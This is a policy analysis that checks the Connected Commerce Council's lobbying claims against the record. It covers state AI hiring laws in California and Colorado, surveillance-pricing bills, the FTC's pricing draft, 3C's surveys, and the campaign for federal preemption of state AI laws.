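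The Senate did not pass AB 1018 before the session ended, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead. There is no evidence that 3C's opposition decided the outcome. 3C was one of more than 60 opponents listed in July 2025, and the Judiciary Committee linked that month's concessions to objections from CalChamber's coalition and the financial industry. Newsom did sign SB 947, which sets narrower rules for employers on automated decisions at work, according to Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

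### The 2,000-résumé claim about Colorado

3C also used hiring software as an example in its *RFI Response*, a 2025 comment to the White House science office. It wrote that Colorado had "already adopted rules" with serious costs for even the smallest firms. 3C claimed that a small business using AI to screen more than 2,000 résumés a year would have to pay for third-party audits to prove that the tools hadn't led to discrimination, and that the tool's developer would have to submit an audit too.

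Colorado's SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. They could do the assessment themselves or hire a contractor, and none of the law's duties depended on the number of résumés.

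The law also exempted businesses with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the risk programme and from doing their own impact assessment if they used the system as intended, didn't train it on their own data, and made the developer's assessment available to consumers. They still had to tell applicants about the system, explain adverse decisions, and offer correction and appeal. Small firms would therefore have had some expenses, but not the audit costs that 3C described.

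The April 2025 version of AB 1018 fits 3C's description much better. Its threshold of 6,000 people in three years equals 2,000 a year, and it would have required audits from both the deployer and the developer. 3C most likely confused the two states. California had never adopted the rule, and in July Bauer-Kahan had agreed to remove the deployers' audit, before the White House office asked for comments in September. The mistake affects 3C's main example of what an existing state AI law would cost a small business.

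Colorado replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189 in May 2026, before the original law took effect, so no business had to comply with it. CalChamber called the new law "a substantial retreat". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, and businesses get a chance to fix violations first. The replacement supports the broader complaint that Colorado's first attempt was unworkable, but it doesn't make the audit claim true.

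### Abandoned carts and California's pricing bills

3C also warned that limits on data-based pricing would end ordinary discounts. Its favourite example is the abandoned-cart coupon. Suppose a customer puts a $40 baby blanket in her online cart and leaves without paying. The shop's software then emails her a 10% coupon, so she pays $36 while another customer pays $40. The shop has used data about her to set a lower price.

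Chris Ward, a Democratic Assembly member, wrote AB 446. Consumer Reports, a co-sponsor, described it in *California's Surveillance Pricing Protection Act (AB 446) fails to advance California legislature* as a ban on customised prices based on personal data that a business gathers with electronic surveillance technology. A coupon for a blanket left in a cart could fall under this description if the shop tracked the cart electronically. *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*, by Consumer Watchdog, another co-sponsor, mentions exceptions for people who join loyalty programmes and for groups that commonly get discounts, but leaving a blanket in a cart fits neither. Mak, the baby-products seller, was therefore reasonably concerned about cart coupons. Her claim that the bill would make it harder to reward loyal customers was weaker, because she could have done that through a loyalty programme.

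Small Business Majority, which had also opposed 3C over the antitrust bill, supported AB 446. A small retailer could want the bill because large chains have far more data for tailoring prices. Consumer Watchdog argued that surveillance pricing suits large companies with sophisticated technology and that small firms are more likely to change prices in response to the market. Cart coupons are an exception, since inexpensive software can send them automatically. The two small-business groups focused on different effects of the bill, and neither group's position shows what most owners wanted.

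The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed AB 446 to groceries, which would have excluded Mak's baby products. Ward then withdrew the bill because the change had weakened it too much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sponsor Pulls California Data-Based Pricing Bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government named CalChamber among the groups that had made stopping the bill a priority.

Ward tried again in 2026 with AB 2564. The April version had two exceptions, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026). A retailer could charge customers different prices if the difference came only from the cost of serving them. It could also offer a discount if it published the conditions and gave the discount to everyone who met them.

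A loyalty discount with published terms could meet the second condition. The cart coupon could meet it only if the shop announced that anyone who abandoned a cart would get 10% off. Many customers would then abandon their carts on purpose, turning the coupon into a general price cut. 3C's warning was sound here, even though the bill didn't ban the coupon outright. Crowell & Moring's *Surveillance Pricing Update* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, went further in June, saying that the bill did not preserve discounts. In August, CalChamber's *Setting the Record Straight on AB 2564* (2026) objected that the bill still applied to price cuts as well as increases.

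The final version of the bill allowed more discounts. According to Consumer Watchdog, retailers could have offered discounts based on a customer's past purchases, products saved online or abandoned carts, made offers to first-time visitors, and tried to win back former members. If so, Senator Christopher Cabaldon was wrong to claim during the final debate that small shops would lose the ability to offer discounts.

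3C made a narrower complaint after the bill failed. In 3C's *California Small Businesses Breathe Sigh of Relief at Failure of Bill* (2026), Kerry Mellin, who owns EaZyHold in Calabasas, said AB 2564 would have forced her to tell all her customers how to get her cart discounts, so she would probably have stopped offering them. Consumer Watchdog's list of permitted discounts doesn't address this objection, because a legal discount can still stop working once every customer knows how to get it.

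The Senate passed AB 2564 by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August 2026, but the Assembly never voted on the Senate's changes, and LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) still lists the bill as awaiting that vote. Consumer Watchdog blamed "small business fear mongering", which suggests that 3C's argument helped defeat the bill. But CalChamber and others made the same argument, and Consumer Watchdog doesn't mention 3C.

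### New York and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's legislature went further than California's and sent the One Fair Price Act to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill is meant to stop businesses from using personal data to set individual prices. In October 2026, 3C and the Bronx Chamber of Commerce held a meeting between local business owners and lawmakers, including Emérita Torres, the bill's Assembly sponsor. 3C's *Bronx Small Businesses Meet with New York Lawmakers* (2026) acknowledged that the bill protects some discounts and loyalty programmes but said that other legitimate promotions could fall outside the exceptions.

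3C's warning is therefore weak for a loyalty discount that meets the bill's terms. The bill's effect on the cart coupon is less certain. Owners discussed abandoned-cart reminders at the meeting and questioned how the disclosure and eligibility rules would apply to automated discounts, but 3C didn't identify a provision that would forbid the coupon. It asked for clarification and amendments, a more modest request than the vetoes it sought in California. Desmond West, who runs an IT company, said he adjusts his prices to help startups and small businesses. His customers are other businesses, so a law about personal data may not affect those discounts. As of 21 October, Hochul had not acted on the bill.

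The FTC's draft policy said that personalised pricing without adequate disclosure probably violates the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The shop could still send the blanket coupon if it clearly explained that it had used the customer's data. In a September comment, *3C Urges FTC to Protect Small Businesses' Access to Digital Pricing* (2026), 3C supported action against deceptive pricing but argued that such notices would scare customers away from discounts. This is doubtful for the cart coupon, because someone who receives an email about the blanket she left behind already knows what the shop noticed. 3C is more convincing on the cost of working out what each notice must contain, since few small shops have a lawyer on staff.

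3C also complained that the FTC hadn't separated prices based on consumer data from prices based on market data, such as stock levels, shipping costs and competitors' prices. A clear distinction would help shops that use pricing software. But by 3C's own account, the draft describes personalised pricing as consumer profiling, which wouldn't include charging every Californian more because shipping there costs more.

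3C made its best point when it asked the FTC to consider what each business knew and controlled when assigning responsibility. Small merchants use marketplaces, advertising tools and loyalty software whose data processing they "neither control nor can independently audit". Small employers that buy hiring software have the same problem. In 2025, AB 1018 would have required developers to test such systems, pay for outside audits and share their test results with buyers, but 3C opposed it because of the cost.

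## The campaign for one federal AI law

3C wants state bills like these preempted by a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It has asked for this since at least March 2025, along with lighter rules and more training for small firms. It has been much vaguer about what the federal law should require.

### What 3C asked for

On 15 March 2025, 3C commented on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. In *3C's Response* (2025), it asked the government to invest in AI training, with universities and technology companies as partners. It warned against treating every use of AI as high-risk, because small businesses mostly use the tools for marketing and customer service. It suggested regulating sensitive fields such as health care, finance and law enforcement. It opposed making all users of a model liable for the model's flaws. Above all, it wanted a federal "AI privacy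 framework" that would supersede state laws.

3C didn't repeat the list of sensitive fields in its later comments and press statements. When its signatories opposed California's AB 1018 that June, they didn't ask the state to limit the bill to those fields.

Some of 3C's requests in March directly concerned only companies that build AI models. It wanted a "fair use" approach to copyright, which would let developers train models on protected works without permission, and exemptions for text and data mining. A shop might get cheaper AI tools if developers pay less for data, but a small publisher or photographer could lose licence fees, and 3C didn't mention businesses like these.

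That autumn, in its comment to the White House science office, 3C dropped the request for training and put preemption first. It also objected to proposals that developers list every copyrighted work used to train a model. It came closest to asking for a small-business exemption when it wrote that firms shouldn't face extra rules "simply because they are using AI-powered tools" for ordinary, legal activities. Taken literally, that wording would exempt hiring software, since screening résumés is both ordinary and legal.

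3C took up training again in November, when Retzlaff endorsed a House bill in *3C Voices Support for the AI for Mainstreet Act* (2025). Under the bill, the Small Business Administration's local development centres would help owners evaluate and use AI tools. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in January 2026. Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Introduce Bill to Help Small Businesses Succeed in Digital Economy* (2026) that the training would include how to protect data and intellectual property. 3C backed that version too, in *3C Supports Sens. Young and Cantwell's AI for Mainstreet Act* (2026). By April the House had passed the bill, according to an opinion letter in the Deseret News (2026). Training is the part of 3C's programme that most clearly benefits small firms, though AI companies would also gain customers from it.

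On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Four days later, in *3C Responds to Executive Order on National AI Policy* (2025), Retzlaff called the order's intention "positive" but said Congress still had to pass a law.

On data privacy, 3C went further and endorsed a specific preemption bill, the SECURE Data Act, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee released in April 2026. *Statement from 3C Executive Director Rob Retzlaff* said that more than 20 state privacy laws were "crippling small businesses". In *3C Endorses SECURE Data Act* (June 2026), Retzlaff promised a "single set of clear, balanced guidelines" instead.

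Most small businesses would not have to follow those guidelines. The bill would apply to a business that handles data on more than 200,000 consumers a year and has at least $25 million in revenue, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026). It would also apply to a business that handles data on 100,000 consumers and earns at least a quarter of its revenue from selling that data. If the bill overrides state privacy laws for smaller firms too, most of them would have no such duties, where now they might have several sets. That would save them money but leave their customers with less protection.

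3C objects to the content of privacy laws as well as to the differences between them. In May 2024, it opposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have replaced most state privacy laws (Connected Commerce Council, 2024). Retzlaff said the bill overregulated basic data and that its exemption for small businesses was "meaningless".

In July 2026, 3C published an AI Policy Playbook. On the accompanying website, *AI at Work*, it gives five guidelines:

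- **Consistency:** one national framework that preempts state AI rules.
- **Proportionality:** rules that match the actual risk.
- **Flexibility:** rules that can change with the technology.
- **Accessibility:** compliance guidance that small firms can find and understand.
- **Innovation:** protection for small firms' ability to use AI tools.

A legislator could write two of the guidelines, preemption and free guidance, into a bill. The other three are aims that many supporters of AB 1018 could also accept. The website's one-sentence versions of the guidelines leave open whether a developer must test hiring software for bias, whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation, and who would enforce the law.

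### When another state's law applies to a small firm

Supporters of preemption call differing state laws a "patchwork". In its autumn comment, 3C described small businesses having to track "50 different state laws". Whether a firm must follow another state's AI law depends largely on what it uses the software for.

3C profiles one business on *AI at Work*, Sarah Wells Bags, a Virginia company that makes bags for breast pumps. The company uses AI to edit photographs, automate its finances, improve product listings and help with customer service. Two of the three tools named in the profile come from Google and Amazon, which have both funded 3C. 3C doesn't mention this funding in the profile.

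None of these uses involves the kind of decision that AB 1018 or Colorado's 2024 law covered, so neither would have had much direct effect on the company, even if it had thousands of customers in California and Colorado.

If a similar firm had used software to rank applicants for a remote job, with one applicant in California and another in Colorado, both the April 2025 version of AB 1018 and Colorado's 2024 law would probably have applied. Colorado's small-business exemption could have reduced the work, but the firm would still have had to follow two sets of rules for one vacancy. California could have removed most of that burden with its own exemption, without any federal law.

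3C has a stronger argument on pricing and privacy, because an online shop can have customers in any state. If New York's One Fair Price Act becomes law, a Virginia shop that emails coupons for abandoned carts may need different rules for New Yorkers. It would have to spend time or money learning about the law even if the coupons turned out to be legal.

State AI laws could also affect small firms through the tools they buy. In a June 2025 letter with dozens of local chambers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that AI companies would design their products for the states with the strictest rules, so customers elsewhere would get more limited products. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that every shop would have to deal with 50 laws, because customers would have fewer differences to manage if developers built one product that complied everywhere.

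The available figures don't establish how much the patchwork costs. In a letter published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025), seven small-business groups cited an estimate that California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. They acknowledged that California had since eased the rules, but claimed that state-by-state laws would amplify such costs "exponentially". However, a second state's law would at most add its own costs, and a firm could often reuse its records.

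3C's count of more than 1,000 state AI bills and nearly 100 new laws in 2025 is roughly right. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But neither total shows how many of these measures apply to businesses that only use AI. California's 2025 law SB 53, for example, covers only developers of the most advanced AI models.

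Opponents of preemption object mainly to what would replace the state laws. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told Congress that passing the SECURE Data Act would be worse than passing no federal privacy law. It also described the White House's proposals for AI legislation as "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If Congress overrides the states without writing duties of its own, people could lose rights such as getting an explanation when software rejects them. 3C could answer this objection by saying which duties it would accept in a federal law.

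### The survey and the Playbook's figures

In February 2026, 3C released a survey of 4,004 leaders of businesses with fewer than 500 full-time employees. RXN, 3C's main marketing contractor, ran the survey online between 7 November and 5 December 2025. According to 3C's *The Digital Advantage for Small Businesses*, RXN weighted the answers using census and Small Business Administration data and its own earlier research. The stated margin of error, 1.5 percentage points, is what a simple random sample of that size would give. It doesn't account for the possibility that owners who answer online surveys use more digital tools than other owners, and 3C doesn't explain in its summary how RXN recruited respondents.

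*New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026), a 3C press release, reported that 59% of firms would have to abandon AI tools if costs or regulatory burdens increased. The figure combines two causes and doesn't specify the size of the increase, so an owner who would cancel if the subscription doubled counts the same as one who worries about audits. 3C also reported that 71% preferred a national privacy law to a patchwork of state laws, but neither the release nor the summary gave an equivalent figure for AI laws.

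In the survey, 53% of leaders said AI tools were critical to their success, and the Playbook website gives the same figure for small businesses that "have adopted" AI tools. A firm can use a chatbot to write emails without depending on it, so the two figures should not normally match. The website gives no source, date or sample for any of its figures. The adoption figure could come from another question in the survey, or 3C could have mislabelled the share of leaders who called AI tools critical.

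3C's previous survey had a similar problem. 3C commissioned the Data Catalyst Institute, the nonprofit that Ward incorporated in 2018, to survey 4,000 leaders. *New Study Finds Small Business Leaders Rely on Digital Tools and AI* (2025) reported that 51% used AI and 52% called it critical. If both figures cover the whole sample, more leaders called AI critical than used it. The survey may also have defined AI loosely, since 3C counted virtual assistants such as Siri as AI tools in its 2024 survey (*New Study Finds Small Business Leaders Eager to Add Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2024).

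The Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) report the results up to 4 October 2026. An executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the next round's question, so later answers may not be comparable. Two other measures of AI use are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data, and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

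| Source | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3C's website | Small businesses that "have adopted" AI tools | 53% |
| Census, via Kent Applied | All businesses, use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census, via Willison | Firms with 1–4 employees, average of six rounds | 23.3% |
| Census, via Willison | Firms with 20–49 employees, average of six rounds | 23.8% |
| Census, via Willison | Firms with 250 or more employees, average of six rounds | 40.7% |
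| St. Louis Fed | Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% |

3C's adoption figure is more than twice the Census rate for the smallest firms, but it isn't unusual for a survey of business leaders. The claim that AI is critical to 53% of firms is much harder to believe. In November 2025, while RXN was collecting its answers, only 17.3% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks. A business would normally use a critical tool at least once every two weeks. Some owners may overlook the AI inside their advertising software, but this mistake would have to be very common to explain the difference. Retailers, who are prominent in 3C's campaigns, use AI less than average, at a rate of about 14% in the spring, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms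 With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

3C also says on its website that, among small businesses that use AI, 82% report revenue gains, a third report gains of at least 25%, and 62% save 40 or more hours a month, the equivalent of a full working week. The wording doesn't establish that AI caused the extra revenue, which could have come from a good year. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. That sample isn't limited to small American firms, so it doesn't disprove 3C's figures, but 3C would need to publish its method before anyone could rely on them.

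### Visits to Washington and AI workshops

3C also uses its survey in its lobbying. Thirty-four small-business leaders went to Washington in 2026 to meet dozens of elected officials and their staff. One was Gabe Silverman, a partner at a marketing agency in Montana. He said state-by-state privacy and AI laws would "severely impede" his ability to compete with larger firms, according to the Missoula Current's *Missoula small business owner promotes AI, tech in D.C. visit*. The article repeated 3C's finding that more than half of small businesses consider AI critical, but didn't mention who funds 3C.

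Silverman uses AI for communication, sales, design and development, so he can speak credibly about how useful the tools are. But in the article he doesn't name a state law that would stop him using them or estimate what one would cost him.

State representative Jawaharial Williams spoke at 3C's October workshop in Chicago before the training began. Anthony Qaiyum said AI helps his 151-year-old pharmacy, Merz Apothecary, work more efficiently. He and the other speakers told the audience that business owners don't need to be policy experts to take part in these debates. That is fair advice, though legislators still need someone to explain which provision causes the problem.

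The training doesn't look like an advertisement for 3C's funders, because the *3C AI Webinar Resource Guide* (2025) links to tools from other companies, including Claude and ElevenLabs. The guide advises owners not to upload sensitive customer data and to publish an AI policy on their websites. Both are sensible precautions for a small firm under any state's law.

### The moratorium and the most advanced models

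In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Unlike the framework 3C wanted, it would have blocked state rules without first replacing them with federal ones. 3C does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium. Google and Meta are on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, but 3C is not. 3C also did not sign the U.S. Chamber's letter supporting the moratorium or a similar letter from seven small-business groups. This is mild evidence against the idea that 3C backs whatever Google wants, though Google had plenty of other allies.

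3C also doesn't seem to have taken a position on bills about the most advanced AI models. None of the press releases it listed for July to November 2025 is about SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which set safety rules for the developers of such models. It doesn't appear to have commented on the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill on the same subject, either. This is understandable, since few if any of its members will ever train such a model. But 3C asked the White House for a framework that preempts state laws on AI development as well as deployment, with no exception for safety laws. Its proposal could therefore override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and 3C hasn't explained how that would help small businesses.

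### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that broadly overrides state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Trump's December order threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money, but it didn't repeal any of those laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no power to do so.

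In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposal would still let states enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, against AI developers and users, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy*. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement, separate from its draft on pricing, under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits challenging it.

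Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would have kept state rules for businesses that deploy or use AI, so a small firm would still have faced different state laws on software used in hiring.

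On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws. 3C instead wants a national framework that replaces state rules. That framework's chances will probably get worse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.
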